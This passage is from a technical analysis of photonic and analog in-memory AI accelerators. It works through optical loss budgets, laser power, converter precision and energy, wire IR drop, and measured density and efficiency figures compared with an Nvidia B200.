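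Real receivers also have thermal noise from the random motion of electrons in the circuit. *Delocalized Photonic Deep Learning on the Internet's Edge* (2022) gives this noise as √(*kTC*)/*q* electrons per reading, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature, *C* the receiver's capacitance and *q* the charge of an electron. A capacitance of 100 femtofarads at room temperature gives about 130 electrons. A fast receiver with a 50-ohm input that takes 10 billion samples a second has nearly 1,000 electrons of noise.

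Thermal noise doesn't depend on the light, so an extra bit takes only twice as many photons instead of four times. It still dominates at low precision:

| Output precision | Photons needed against shot noise alone | Photons needed against 1,000 electrons of thermal noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 256 | 16,000 |
| 6 bits | 4,096 | 64,000 |
| 8 bits | 65,536 | 256,000 |

Al-Qadasi's group put both kinds of noise into one receiver equation. With their 50-ohm receiver at 10 GS/s, a detector needs about 7.5 µW to resolve 1 bit and 62 µW to resolve 4 bits. With a 10 mW laser, that leaves 31 dB for losses at 1 bit and 22 dB at 4 bits.

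The equation also includes relative intensity noise, the flicker in the laser's brightness. This noise grows in proportion to the signal, so a stronger laser doesn't reduce its effect. At the −140 dB per hertz that Al-Qadasi and colleagues assume, it limits the output to about 6.6 bits at 10 GS/s and 8.3 bits at 1 GS/s. By this equation, an 8-bit result at 10 GS/s requires a quieter laser or a circuit that cancels the flicker, whatever the laser power.

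### The laser's electricity

Zhu and colleagues combine loss and precision in one formula for the electrical power of the laser:

*P* = [10^((*S* + *IL*)/10) × 2^*b* / η] × 1/(1 − 10^(−*ER*/10)).

*P* is in milliwatts, *IL* is the total insertion loss in decibels, including splitting, and *b* is the number of output bits. The laser's wall-plug efficiency, η, is the fraction of its electricity that it turns into light. The extinction ratio, *ER*, is how much darker a modulator's "off" state is than its "on" state, in decibels. Zhu's group describe *S* as a required signal-to-noise margin, but *SKYLIGHT* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with *S* as the detector's sensitivity in dBm, which makes the units consistent.

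With a sensitivity of −25 dBm, a loss of 20 dB and 8 output bits, the laser must emit 10^(−0.5) × 256, or 81 mW, before the correction for the modulator. Dividing by 0.2 for a laser that is 20% efficient and by 0.9 for a modulator with an extinction ratio of 10 dB gives 0.45 W of electricity. Either another 3 dB of loss or a ninth bit doubles this to 0.90 W, and both together raise it to 1.8 W.

The formula adds 3 dB of optical power for each bit of precision, which is correct when thermal noise dominates. When shot noise dominates, each bit requires 6 dB more, so the formula underestimates the power needed for high precision.

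With the same settings and the losses in the table of mesh sizes, a 16-channel mesh would need 0.2 to 0.9 W of laser power. At 1 GHz that mesh performs 0.51 TOPS, so the laser alone would limit it to between 0.5 and 2.2 TOPS/W. The B200 achieves 4.5 TOPS/W, counting everything on the chip. A 64-channel mesh would need 11 W at the low end of the loss range and 2,900 W at the high end, mostly because of a 0.3 dB difference in loss per MZI.

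A designer also can't simply turn up the laser, because silicon absorbs photons in pairs at high intensity, so part of the extra light is lost in the waveguide. *A Low-Dissipation and Scalable GEMM Accelerator with Silicon Nitride Photonics* (2024) calculates that silicon nitride, which doesn't absorb light in this way, supports at least 1.5 times as many multipliers as an earlier silicon design.

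### The case for 4 by 4

Jahannia's group at the University of Florida argues that the practical unit of a photonic accelerator is a 4 by 4 core, and that larger machines should combine many of these cores. For a 16 by 16 mesh, they estimate about 6.5 dB of insertion loss and 12 dB of fan-out loss. They conclude that the sum exceeds the 15 to 20 dB that a chip can tolerate without amplifiers.

The sum is 18.5 dB, which is inside that range. Adding 1.6 dB for coupling brings it to 20.1 dB, so a 16 by 16 mesh is at the edge of the largest budget and well over the smallest. A 4 by 4 mesh loses 8.5 to 10 dB, well under both. At 0.4 dB per MZI, which roughly reproduces the paper's 6.5 dB, a 15 dB budget allows 9 channels and a 20 dB budget allows about 15.

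Jahannia and colleagues also attribute the 4 by 4 limit to phase errors, sensitivity to heat and manufacturing yield. All three get worse as a mesh grows, but the researchers don't quantify them. They also cite fabricated 4 by 4 circuits, which show what laboratories have built so far. Their simulations of larger machines take the 4 by 4 core as a fixed input, so the simulations don't test the limit.

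A 2021 analysis by Al-Qadasi's group, which has been cited for an upper bound of "tens of elements" per side, found a maximum of about 35 by 35 for MZI meshes and 85 by 85 for microrings. Both figures assume a 10 mW laser, a data rate of 10 GS/s and 1-bit signals. A usable band of 50 nm with channels 0.8 nm apart holds only 62 wavelengths, a limit that is not accounted for in the microring figure.

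Most of the gap between 35 and the Florida group's sizes comes from precision. With a 10 mW laser, a loss budget of 15 to 20 dB leaves 0.1 to 0.3 mW at the detector, which is enough for 4.6 to 5.8 bits at 10 GS/s by the receiver equation. At 1 bit the budget is 31 dB, and the extra 11 to 16 dB allow more channels.

Slower signals also allow a larger core, because a receiver with less bandwidth admits less noise. When thermal noise dominates, going from 10 to 1 GS/s lowers the optical power the receiver needs by about 5 dB, but each device then performs a tenth as many operations per second.

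An exact sum of *N* inputs needs log₂ *N* more bits than each input, so adding sixty-four 4-bit inputs takes a 10-bit output. Al-Qadasi's group show that a network that tolerates rounding off those extra bits could run on as little as 1/*N* of the laser light. Whether a particular network tolerates the rounding can't be determined from a link budget.

They estimate that at 1 to 4 bits, and with well-insulated heaters, MZI circuits use 3.5 to 17.5 times as much energy per operation as an 8-bit digital MAC on the mature 28 nm node. Microring circuits use 2.6 to 13 times as much. The estimate covers lasers, drivers, heaters and receivers but leaves out main memory, which uses about the same energy with both kinds of chip. Photonic circuits are faster, since their clocks can run at tens of gigahertz.

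### Five ways to arrange microrings

In a microring core, one set of rings encodes each input on its own wavelength, a multiplexer combines the wavelengths into one waveguide, and a second set of rings applies the weights. Designers can change the order of these steps, which changes the losses.

Vatsavai, Karempudi and colleagues (2024) explain why in *A Comparative Analysis of Microrings Based Incoherent Photonic GEMM Accelerators*. If the colours share a waveguide before the rings act on them, each ring also disturbs the neighbouring colours, and every colour has to pass all the rings meant for the others. Combining the colours after the rings avoids both problems, but the light then travels through more waveguide, and the multiplexer can clip the edges of each signal's spectrum.

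In *Scaling Photonic Tensor Cores with Unary and Homodyne Designs*, Alo and Thakkar (2026) applied one power budget to five such arrangements. They assumed a 10 mW laser and a penalty for interference and layout that depends on when the colours are gathered: 5.8 dB if first, 4.8 dB if between modulation and weighting, and 1.8 dB if last. The results are the numbers of MACs one core can do in parallel. One arrangement appears twice because it works with two kinds of encoding.

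| Order of steps | Encoding | 1 GS/s | 5 GS/s | 10 GS/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather, modulate, weight | Analog brightness | 1,296 | 289 | 144 |
| Modulate, gather, weight | Analog brightness | 1,849 | 441 | 225 |
| Modulate, weight, gather | Analog brightness | 3,984 | 2,992 | 2,544 |
| Modulate and weight in one ring, gather | Pulse length and brightness | 6,889 | 1,764 | 900 |
| Gather, then modulate and weight in one ring | Unary pulses | 15,840 | 15,840 | 15,840 |
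| Modulate and weight in one ring, combine on one colour | Unary pulses | 25,600 | 25,600 | 25,600 |

The first two rows are square cores, of 12 by 12 and 15 by 15 at the highest rate. Alo and Thakkar don't state the precision of these rows, but their equations give both sizes at 4 bits if a colour loses 0.01 dB at each ring it passes, as Al-Qadasi's group assume. At 8 bits and 1 GS/s, the same detector needs almost 0.9 mW, which leaves a budget of about 10.5 dB. The second design uses 10.4 dB of that for coupling, modulation and its layout penalty before any splitting, so it could serve only one output.

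The third row assumes 16 outputs, so its 3,984 MACs require 249 inputs, but the paper allows at most 90 colours per core. The figure makes sense only if several inputs share a colour. The paper mentions this sharing for the design in its introduction but not in its description of the circuit.

Unary encoding spreads a number over a train of on-off pulses, so the detector only has to distinguish light from dark. This removes most of the precision problem, but an 8-bit number takes up to 256 pulses, so the 25,600 parallel MACs amount to 100 complete 8-bit MACs per pulse slot. A 4-bit analog core has to split each 8-bit product into four pieces, which cuts the 225 MACs in the second row to about 56. At 10 GS/s, the best unary design's advantage over that row is therefore closer to 2× than to the 114× in the table.

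### Limits that belong to a layout

A link budget can show that a given circuit, made of given parts, stops working beyond a certain size. It can't rule out a different circuit, which is how working 128 by 128 cores can exist alongside a calculated limit of 4 by 4. The published limits differ in nearly every assumption:

| Calculation | Layout | Data rate | Precision | Light available | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
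| Jahannia and colleagues | MZI mesh or rings | Not stated | Not stated | 15–20 dB budget | 4 by 4 |
| Alo and Thakkar | Rings, colours gathered between steps | 10 GS/s | 4 bits (inferred) | 10 mW laser | 15 by 15 |
| Al-Qadasi and colleagues | MZI mesh | 10 GS/s | 1 bit | 10 mW laser | 35 by 35 |
| Al-Qadasi and colleagues | Rings | 10 GS/s | 1 bit | 10 mW laser | 85 by 85 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two-layer crossbar | 0.1–1 GHz | 8-bit output | 10 mW per colour | 144 by 256 |

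The largest core in the table is a simulated design that avoids crossings by putting the row waveguides in a layer of silicon nitride and the column waveguides in the silicon below. Zhang's group calculates a loss of 30 to 32 dB for it, of which 24 dB comes from splitting the light among the 256 columns. The same core in a single layer would lose 89.8 dB, more than half of it from crossings.

That comparison depends on the loss assumed for each crossing. Zhang's group assume 0.23 dB, which adds up to more than 50 dB over the roughly 260 crossings on the longest path. At the 0.02 dB that Jahannia's group give for the best crossings, the total would be about 5 dB.

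The crossbar in the 2020 tensor core loses more light than a mesh. It sends an equal share of the light to every cell, so the loss grows with the number of cells rather than the number of channels. Splitting the light for a 64 by 64 matrix loses 36 dB, compared with 18 dB in a mesh, and each coupler and crossing adds about 0.1 dB.

Optical amplifiers can recover some of the lost light. Al-Qadasi's group calculate that one amplifier would let an MZI mesh reach 55 by 55 at 4 bits. But amplifiers add noise, so a circuit can use only one or two in a row. They also consume a lot of power. In the simulated crossbar, they lower the loss from 32 to 28.6 dB but raise the core's total power from 14.4 to 70.6 W.

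The 14.4 W figure is doubtful. With the settings Zhang's group list (a sensitivity of −25 dBm, 8 bits, 20% efficiency and an extinction ratio of only 1.17 dB), their laser formula gives 17 W for one wavelength at a loss of 30 dB, and the core has 144 inputs, each on its own laser line. They also assume that the modulators lose 3 dB, but the version they have built loses about 5 dB. The two-layer design removes most of the crossing loss, but the low laser power they report doesn't follow from the formula.

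## Converters and wires in analog memory arrays, from circuit analysis

The size of an analog memory array depends on the converters that turn each column's result into bits and on the resistance of the wires that join its cells. The array has no link budget because it uses no light.

### How a column adds

*Fundamental Limits on the Precision of In-memory Architectures* (Gonugondla, Sakr and colleagues, 2020) sorts 21 published designs by how their columns add. In current summing, a circuit at the end of the column's wire holds the wire's voltage steady while it measures the total current. In charge summing, each cell draws current from the wire for a time that represents its input, and the drop in the wire's voltage represents the sum. In charge redistribution, each cell charges a small capacitor according to its product, and switches then connect the capacitors, which settle at their average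 voltage.

All of these methods perform hundreds of additions at once and use little energy. But an ADC with *b* bits rounds its input to the nearest of 2^*b* steps across its range, so it loses any difference smaller than a step, however accurate the array is.

The wire's voltage range is also fixed, because it can't exceed the chip's supply voltage. In charge summing, a cell that draws 10 µA for 100 picoseconds from a wire with a capacitance of 200 femtofarads (fF) lowers the wire's voltage by 5 mV. Gonugondla and colleagues put the usable voltage swing at 0.8 to 0.9 V in a 65 nm process, so about 170 such cells use up the range. A designer can add rows only by shrinking each cell's contribution, which brings it closer to the noise. By their calculation, accepting 3 dB more noise doubles the possible number of rows.

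### How many bits the sum needs

An exact result needs enough bits to tell apart every sum that the column can produce:

*B*out = *B*x + *B*w + log₂ *N*,

where *B*x and *B*w are the bits of the inputs and weights and *N* is the number of rows. With 8-bit inputs, 4-bit weights and 256 rows, the output needs 8 + 4 + 8 = 20 bits. The largest input is 255 and the largest weight 15, so one product can reach 3,825 and the whole column 979,200. That is just under 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

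No ADC on such an array could achieve 20-bit precision. Over a 1 V range, each step would be about 1 microvolt, while thermal noise alone is about 64 microvolts on a 1-picofarad capacitor at room temperature.

Real designs convert to far fewer bits because most of the 20 carry little information. The products in a column have both signs and partly cancel, so the typical size of the sum grows with √*N* while its largest possible value grows with *N*. At 256 rows, a typical sum reaches about a sixteenth of the range, so the top four bits are almost always empty. The lowest bits represent differences smaller than the error from rounding the inputs and weights.

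Gonugondla and colleagues therefore set the ADC's range to four standard deviations of the sum and let the rare larger values clip. If the sum follows a bell curve, fewer than one value in a thousand clips. With a *b*-bit ADC, the signal is stronger than the rounding error by about 6*b* + 4.8 − 12 decibels, which is 41 dB for 8 bits. In their simulations of columns with 7-bit inputs and weights, an 8-bit ADC met a 40 dB target for any number of rows. The exact rule assigned 16 to 20 bits, and keeping the full range but dropping the lowest bits required 11 to 13 bits.

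Whether 40 dB is enough depends on the network. The same group reports that image classifiers need between 10 and 40 dB, depending on the layer, to stay within 1% of their full-precision accuracy. Of the 21 designs they list, 20 used ADCs of 1 to 8 bits and one kept its outputs analog.

To clip at the ADC, the circuit has to amplify the sum before measuring it. Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026) argue in *SMART-AIMC* that this amplification adds noise and that the clipping point shifts with temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing variation, so they exclude clipping from their simulations. Without clipping, a typical sum over 512 rows covers about 1/23 of the range, so a 9-bit ADC uses four or five of its bits on values that hardly ever occur.

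### What a converter costs

Engineers compare ADCs with a simple scaling law:

*P* = FoM × 2^*b* × *f*,

where *P* is the power, *f* the number of conversions per second and *b* the number of effective bits, meaning those that remain after the converter's own noise. The figure of merit, FoM, is the energy per step of resolution. Dividing by *f* gives the energy of one conversion, which doubles with every bit. The table assumes 10 femtojoules (fJ) per step, a cautious value for a modern ADC, and divides the energy among the 256 MACs of a column.

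| ADC bits | Energy per conversion | ADC energy per MAC, 256 rows | Smallest capacitor for thermal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 pJ | 0.6 fJ | 0.01 fF |
| 6 | 0.64 pJ | 2.5 fJ | 0.2 fF |
| 8 | 2.6 pJ | 10 fJ | 3.3 fF |
| 10 | 10 pJ | 40 fJ | 52 fF |
| 12 | 41 pJ | 160 fJ | 830 fF |
| 20 | 10,500 pJ | 41,000 fJ | 55 million fF |

An 8-bit ADC uses little energy per MAC compared with the B200's 440 fJ, but a 20-bit ADC would use more than 90 times as much as the GPU.

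The last column shows the capacitance at which thermal noise equals the ADC's rounding error over a 1 V range. This capacitance quadruples with each added bit. Up to about 10 bits, it is so small that other parts of the circuit determine the energy. Above that, most of the energy goes into charging the capacitor, so the energy also quadruples with each added bit. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) also places the change at roughly 10 bits. The table's energy may therefore be too low by a factor of four at 12 bits and about 1,000 at 20 bits.

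The converter's area grows with precision for similar reasons. The usual ADC in these arrays determines one bit at a time by comparing the input with voltages set by a bank of capacitors sized 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each extra bit doubles the number of unit capacitors. The units also have to match more closely, and halving the random mismatch between two capacitors takes four times the area. The capacitor bank therefore grows by a factor of two to four per bit, while the comparator and logic grow slowly. At 2 fF/µm², a typical value for capacitors made from a chip's metal layers, the 55 million fF for 20 bits would cover 27 mm².

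Even an 8-bit ADC is much larger than the column it serves. *Analog-to-Digital Converter Design for Diverse Performance Computing-in-Memory Systems* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists one designed for memory arrays that occupies 0.0025 mm² and makes 70 million conversions a second. A standard memory cell at 28 nm takes up about 0.13 µm², so a column of 256 cells covers about 33 µm², and the ADC takes up as much area as 75 columns. *Comprehending In-memory Computing Trends via Proper Benchmarking* (Shanbhag and Roy, 2022) gives an extreme case in which the converters and sensing circuits took up 90% of the array's total area.

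These figures imply a ceiling on compute density. With 256 rows, the ADC that Xiao and colleagues list would complete 36 billion operations a second, or 14 TOPS/mm² of converter area. If each 8-bit MAC takes four conversions, the ceiling is 3.6 TOPS/mm². That is only slightly above the B200's 2.8 TOPS/mm², and it leaves out the area of the memory cells.

The DACs on the input side add less overhead, because each one drives a whole row and so serves every column. Many designs use timing instead of a DAC. Luquin, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, simulated an IBM design that represents an input by the length of a voltage pulse. An 8-bit signed input needs pulses of up to 127 nanoseconds. Sending the upper four bits of the magnitude first and then the lower three cuts the time to 22 nanoseconds, but makes the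 error in the final output 2.6 times as large.

### Working with fewer or smaller converters

The simplest way to save converter area is to share one ADC among several columns, but this does not raise compute density because the ADC still produces one result at a time. With the areas above, one column and its ADC occupy about 2,530 µm², and eight columns with one ADC occupy 2,760 µm². Throughput per unit area falls by 8%, but each unit of area holds about seven times as many weights. With 64 columns per ADC, throughput per unit area falls by 45%. Shanbhag and Roy single out a design with that ratio for leaving much of its array idle.

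Splitting each 8-bit product into four 4-bit products, as a 4-bit optical core also has to do, reduces the number of bits each conversion needs. With 256 rows, an exact output needs 16 bits instead of 24, but every product takes four conversions.

Slicing down to single bits makes the result nearly exact, since a column of 256 one-bit products produces a count from 0 to 256, which fits in 9 bits. An 8-bit product then takes 64 conversions. At 10 fJ per step, these conversions use about 1,300 fJ per MAC, three times the B200's total. Similarly, using 16 rows at a time instead of 256 saves four bits per conversion but takes 16 times as many conversions.

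Chen, Stouraiti and Verma vary the ADC resolution within one chip. An ADC that determines its output bit by bit can stop early, so the same circuit can work at 9 or 12 bits. Their method estimates how much an error in each output would raise the network's overall error, and gives 12 bits to the most sensitive outputs. Because all 32 outputs of an array must share one resolution, the method also reorders the outputs to group those with similar sensitivity.

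They tested it in simulation on Llama-2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. Average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tests was 66.6% with digital 8-bit arithmetic. Using 12 bits for 80% of the conversions gave 65.8% accuracy and a modelled efficiency of 16.9 TOPS/W. Using 12 bits for about a sixth of them raised the efficiency to 22.8 TOPS/W but lowered accuracy to 59.9%. When that sixth was chosen at random, accuracy was 47.9%.

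The efficiencies cover the layers with fixed weights and leave out the attention products, which the design computes digitally. They are higher than the digital baseline's 2.4 TOPS/W in the same 28 nm model, but that baseline is only about half the B200's 4.5. The efficiencies also imply that the ADCs use only about 2 fJ per step, so the modeled converters are several times as efficient as those assumed in the table. Two of the three researchers work at EnCharge AI, a start-up that develops analog chips of this kind.

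Software can also make better use of a fixed ADC by clipping the largest inputs and weights digitally before they reach the array, so that each ADC step corresponds to a smaller difference in the final output. In *IMC-CLINIC*, Chen, Chen and Verma (2026) choose the clipping points by minimizing a formula that combines the clipping error with the rounding errors of the inputs, weights and ADC. With 9-bit ADCs, accuracy was 6.5 to 11.5 percentage points higher than with clipping points from a conventional search. This is again a simulated result from researchers with links to EnCharge AI.

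Another difficulty is that a few outputs of a layer are often much larger than the rest. If all columns of an array share one ADC range, it has to fit the largest outputs, so the smaller ones are digitized in coarse steps. Giving each column its own range would need reference circuits about as large as the ADC itself, according to Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*. They instead multiply the weights by a fixed matrix that spreads large values evenly over the outputs, and digital logic reverses the mixing.

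The two researchers simulated arrays of resistive memory, whose cells hold a conductance set by voltage pulses, with 6-bit ADCs. The language model Phi-4 scored 27.0% on a set of tests one day after the cells were programmed, compared with 74.4% in ordinary arithmetic. After they mixed the weights and inputs and subtracted the average input, it scored 72.2%. The errors in this test came from both the converters and the memory cells, which drift after programming. Undoing the mixing in a block of 256 outputs takes about seven extra digital additions per output, far fewer than the 256 or more MACs needed for each output.

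Rojkov and colleagues address the range problem inside the array. Language models often use low-precision floating-point numbers, each made of a few significant digits and an exponent. Conventional arrays shift all the inputs to a common exponent before multiplying, so a single large value pushes the others towards zero. The proposed cell multiplies only the significant digits, then passes its charge to the column through a capacitor whose size depends on the exponent. Digital logic tracks the exponents and rescales the ADC's result.

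According to the study's calculations, this normalization lowers the required ADC resolution by at least 1.5 bits, and by more than 6 bits for inputs with rare, very large values like those in language models. The most precise version needs an adder and a decoder in every cell and a tree of adders for every column. Sharing the exponent logic along a row takes less circuitry but normalizes only the inputs. The study models energy in a 28 nm process for arrays of 32 by 32 cells but doesn't estimate area, so how much the extra logic would reduce density is unknown.

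### The same converters in photonic chips

A photodetector produces a current, so a photonic chip needs the same ADCs as an analog memory chip, and the formula for exact output bits applies to both. At 8 bits and 10 fJ per step, the ADCs use 20 fJ per MAC in a 128 by 128 core. In a 4 by 4 core, the size that Jahannia and colleagues recommend, they use 640 fJ per MAC, more than the whole B200 uses. A larger core therefore reduces the converter energy per MAC but increases the optical losses.

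Faster converters are harder to build. Each 8-bit ADC in this example draws 26 mW at 10 billion conversions a second, and very fast ADCs usually need more energy per conversion step than slow ones.

### Voltage lost along the wire

In a current-summing array, the wire itself causes errors. Suppose that all *N* cells in a column have conductance *G* and receive the read voltage *V*, and that the wire has a resistance *r* between neighbouring cells. Each cell adds a current *GV*. The last stretch of wire before the ADC carries the current of all *N* cells, the stretch before it carries that of *N* − 1, and so on to the far end. The voltage lost between the ADC and the farthest cell is

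*rGV* × (*N* + (*N* − 1) + … + 1) ≈ *V* × *rGN*²/2.

The farthest cell thus loses a fraction *rGN*²/2 of its read voltage and contributes too little current. Engineers call this loss IR drop, after the product of current and resistance. It grows with the square of the number of rows. With illustrative values of 1 ohm per cell and 10 microsiemens, *rG* is 10⁻⁵:

| Rows | First-order drop at the farthest cell | Full solution at the farthest cell | Loss in the column's total current |
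|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 128 | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| 256 | 33% | 26% | 17% |
| 512 | 131% | 62% | 43% |

At 512 rows the first-order formula gives a drop larger than the read voltage, which is impossible. It assumes that every cell passes its full current, but a cell that receives less voltage passes less current. Including this effect gives a drop of 1 − 1/cosh(*N*√(*rG*)) at the farthest cell, and the last two columns use that solution. The first-order formula is accurate up to about 128 rows for these values.

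The worst-case drop occurs when all cells conduct fully at once. Many designs that use pairs of cells for signed weights reduce the drop by letting positive and negative currents cancel in the column. But with these values, a column could have only 28 rows before the worst-case drop at the farthest cell exceeded 0.4%, one step of an 8-bit result.

A designer can reduce IR drop in several ways. Cells with lower conductance draw less current, but their signal is closer to the noise. Wider wires have less resistance but take up more area. Older processes have wider, thicker wires, which lower the resistance per cell even though the cells are longer. Splitting a column in half cuts the drop by a factor of four but doubles the number of conversions. At 64 rows the drop is 2%, but an 8-bit ADC then uses 40 fJ per MAC instead of 10.

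### Training a network to tolerate the errors

Luquin's group at IBM simulated one column of 512 rows to find out how much IR drop matters in a realistic circuit. The simulation used phase-change memory cells and transistor models for a 14 nm process. Positive and negative currents cancel in this column, and its total stays within 100 µA. The illustrative array above would draw about ten times as much.

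Over 200 random sets of inputs and weights, the standard deviation of the error was 2.5% of the output's standard deviation. By the four-standard-deviation formula above, a 6- or 7-bit ADC causes about the same error. A simplified model with IR drop as its only circuit flaw gave 2.3%, so the wire caused most of the circuit's error. Read noise, the random fluctuation of the cells' conductance, caused about as much error as the circuit, and the two together caused less than twice the error of either.

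The group then tested two language models, BERT and ALBERT, on judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They had prepared both with noise-aware training, which adds random errors to the weights so that the network learns to tolerate them. This worked well against read noise and the ADC's rounding. But when they increased IR drop by raising the wire resistance towards ten times its normal value, accuracy fell quickly towards the 50% expected from random guessing.

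Read noise varies at random from one reading to the next, like the noise used in training. IR drop always gives the same error for the same inputs and weights, but that error depends on every active cell in the column and changes during the measurement as the input pulses end one after another. Random noise in training doesn't reproduce this pattern.

A simple calibration recovered much of the loss and let both networks tolerate much more IR drop. The researchers ran sample inputs through the simulated array and computed one scale factor and one offset per column to bring its average output back to the correct value. They expect that training with a model of IR drop would help further, but they didn't try it because the detailed models of circuit and memory cells slow a network's simulation about tenfold. Both networks are small by current standards, so the results don't show how a large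 language model would respond.

### Currents that take a detour

The simplest and densest array is a grid of wires with one memory cell at each crossing. Current can reach a column in this grid by indirect routes called sneak paths. Current from one row can pass through a cell into the wrong column, through a second cell into another row, and through a third into the column the ADC is measuring.

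The effect is severe when a circuit reads a single cell and leaves the other wires unconnected. In an *N* by *N* array of equal cells, the indirect routes together have (*N* − 1)²/(2*N* − 1) times the cell's conductance, or 127 times for 256 rows and columns. This matters because a chip has to read each cell after writing it to check its conductance.

Sneak paths largely disappear during a matrix product, when the chip drives every row and holds every column at a fixed voltage, so the current through each cell depends only on that cell. IR drop disturbs this by making the voltage vary along the wires. During writing, part of the write voltage reaches other cells on the same row and column and can alter their weights.

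Most designs add a transistor to each cell to disconnect it when it is not in use. The transistor usually takes up more area than the memory element because it has to carry the write current. A cell without a transistor can be as small as 4*F*², where *F* is the width of the finest line, or about 0.003 µm² at 28 nm, while a cell with one commonly needs tens of *F*². Phase-change memory needs a write voltage higher than one transistor can withstand, so the IBM design stacks two. The transistor also takes a small part of the read voltage, but this barely affected the error in the IBM simulation.

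### Adding charge instead of current

Arrays that redistribute charge avoid most of these problems. Once the capacitors in a column settle at a common voltage, no current flows, so no voltage drops along the wire. The wire's resistance only delays the settling. If each cell adds a capacitance *C*, the delay is about *rCN*²/2, which is the IR-drop formula with capacitance in place of conductance. At 1 ohm and 1 fF per cell, a 512-row column has a delay of 0.13 nanoseconds and settles to 8-bit accuracy in about 0.7 nanoseconds.

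The capacitors are also more accurate than memory cells, because their capacitance depends on the shape of metal lines, which lithography controls closely. Chen, Stouraiti and Verma conclude that these arrays have largely overcome analog noise and that the ADC is now the main limit on both their accuracy and energy. Developers of such arrays stand to benefit from that conclusion, but Rojkov's group at the University of Waterloo also treats the ADC as the main energy bottleneck as these arrays grow.

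Finer processes don't necessarily improve the analog part. Gonugondla and colleagues calculate that in charge-summing arrays, which use transistor currents, the best achievable accuracy falls as the process gets finer, while the energy for a given accuracy rises. Shanbhag and Roy found that published arrays on finer processes were both denser and more efficient, but they point out that none of the papers reported a column's accuracy alongside its efficiency, so the comparisons don't hold accuracy constant.

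Charge-based arrays give up storage density because they usually keep weights in ordinary on-chip memory, which holds one bit per cell, so an 8-bit weight takes eight cells. Each array in the *SMART-AIMC* simulation has 512 rows and 256 columns and holds 16,384 weights. All 128 arrays together hold about 2.1 million, or 0.03% of Llama-2-7B's weights. The chip has to load the rest from external memory in turn and reuse each set for many inputs to limit reloading. Karfakis and Gupta note that resistive and phase-change arrays are dense enough to keep every weight in place, which avoids reloading, but are subject to IR drop, read noise and drift.

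## Measured photonic processors

In April 2025, *Nature* published papers on two working photonic processors. Lightmatter's has four cores that each multiply by a 128 by 128 matrix, and Lightelligence's has one 64 by 64 core. These cores are far larger than the 4 by 4 core that Jahannia and colleagues consider practical. Both processors are complete systems with converters and control logic, so their results can be used to check density estimates made from single components.

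### How Lightmatter's processor multiplies

Lightmatter's package holds four photonic chips with one core each and two digital control chips. Each core measures 14 by 24.96 mm, including the photonic components and the analog circuits that run them (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). The control chips are made on a 12 nm process, according to *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a review by Lightelligence employees. That process is too new to count as a mature node. Lightmatter's earlier Mars chip similarly paired a 90 nm optical core with a 14 nm digital chip (Lightmatter, 2020).

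Light does only part of the multiplication. A modulator encodes each input in a beam, and waveguides carry a copy of the beam to every output. At each weight, a photodetector circuit turns the light into a current, and a resistive DAC scales that current with a network of resistors switched by the weight's bits. The scaled currents for each output add up on a shared wire, and an ADC digitises the total. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues call this "optical broadcast with electronic weighting and accumulation".

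The controller can change a weight by rewriting a few bits, without waiting for a heater or factoring a matrix. Zhu and colleagues note that this lets the processor run many kinds of network, whereas an MZI mesh can't be reprogrammed fast enough for attention.

The processor uses a number format called adaptive block floating point (ABFP). The controller divides each block of numbers by its largest absolute value, the scale factor, and rounds the results to fixed-point values. The core multiplies these values, and digital logic then multiplies the output by the scale factors.

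Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* explains that the chip also amplifies each analog sum before the ADC measures it, which can clip the largest sums. For sums of 128 products with uniformly distributed inputs and weights, amplifying eight times lets the ADC resolve three more bits and clips only sums more than four standard deviations from zero.

### What it ran, and how accurately

Lightmatter's team ran the image network ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that learned to play Atari games on the chip. The chip also generated Shakespeare-like text and classified film reviews. Lightmatter claims accuracy close to that of 32-bit digital arithmetic without retraining the networks. For example, Liu and colleagues report that the chip running ResNet-18 reached 97.8% of the 32-bit accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

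According to heise's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*, the chip reached 90% of a conventional processor's accuracy in classifying images, but just under 30% in answering questions in natural language. The networks tested are also tiny next to current language models, so the tests are weak evidence that the chip could run such a model.

### Density and power

Lightmatter reports 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The four 128 by 128 cores have 65,536 multipliers, so the figure matches one multiplication per multiplier every nanosecond. Lightmatter therefore almost certainly counts a multiply-accumulate (MAC) as one operation and runs the cores at 1 GHz. Counting each MAC as two operations gives 131 TOPS. This is the more favorable estimate, because if Lightmatter had already counted two, the cores would run at 0.5 GHz and the throughput would be 65.5 TOPS.

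The four photonic chips cover 1,398 mm². The processor uses 78 W of electrical power and 1.6 W of optical power.

| | Lightmatter's processor | Nvidia B200, 16-bit | Nvidia B200, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 131 TOPS | 2,250 TOPS | 4,500 TOPS |
| Area | 1,398 mm² (photonic chips only) | 1,600 mm² | 1,600 mm² |
| Compute density | 0.094 TOPS/mm² | 1.4 TOPS/mm² | 2.8 TOPS/mm² |
| Power | 80 W | 1,000 W | 1,000 W |
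| Efficiency | 1.6 TOPS/W | 2.25 TOPS/W | 4.5 TOPS/W |
| Transistors | 50 billion | 208 billion | 208 billion |

The B200 is 15 times as dense at 16 bits and 30 times as dense at 8 bits. The 8-bit comparison is probably fairer, because the analog core works on fixed-point values and was far less accurate on language questions than a 16-bit digital chip. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues list a lower density for Lightmatter, 0.047 TOPS/mm², because they don't double the 65.5 trillion figure, although their formula counts a MAC as two operations.

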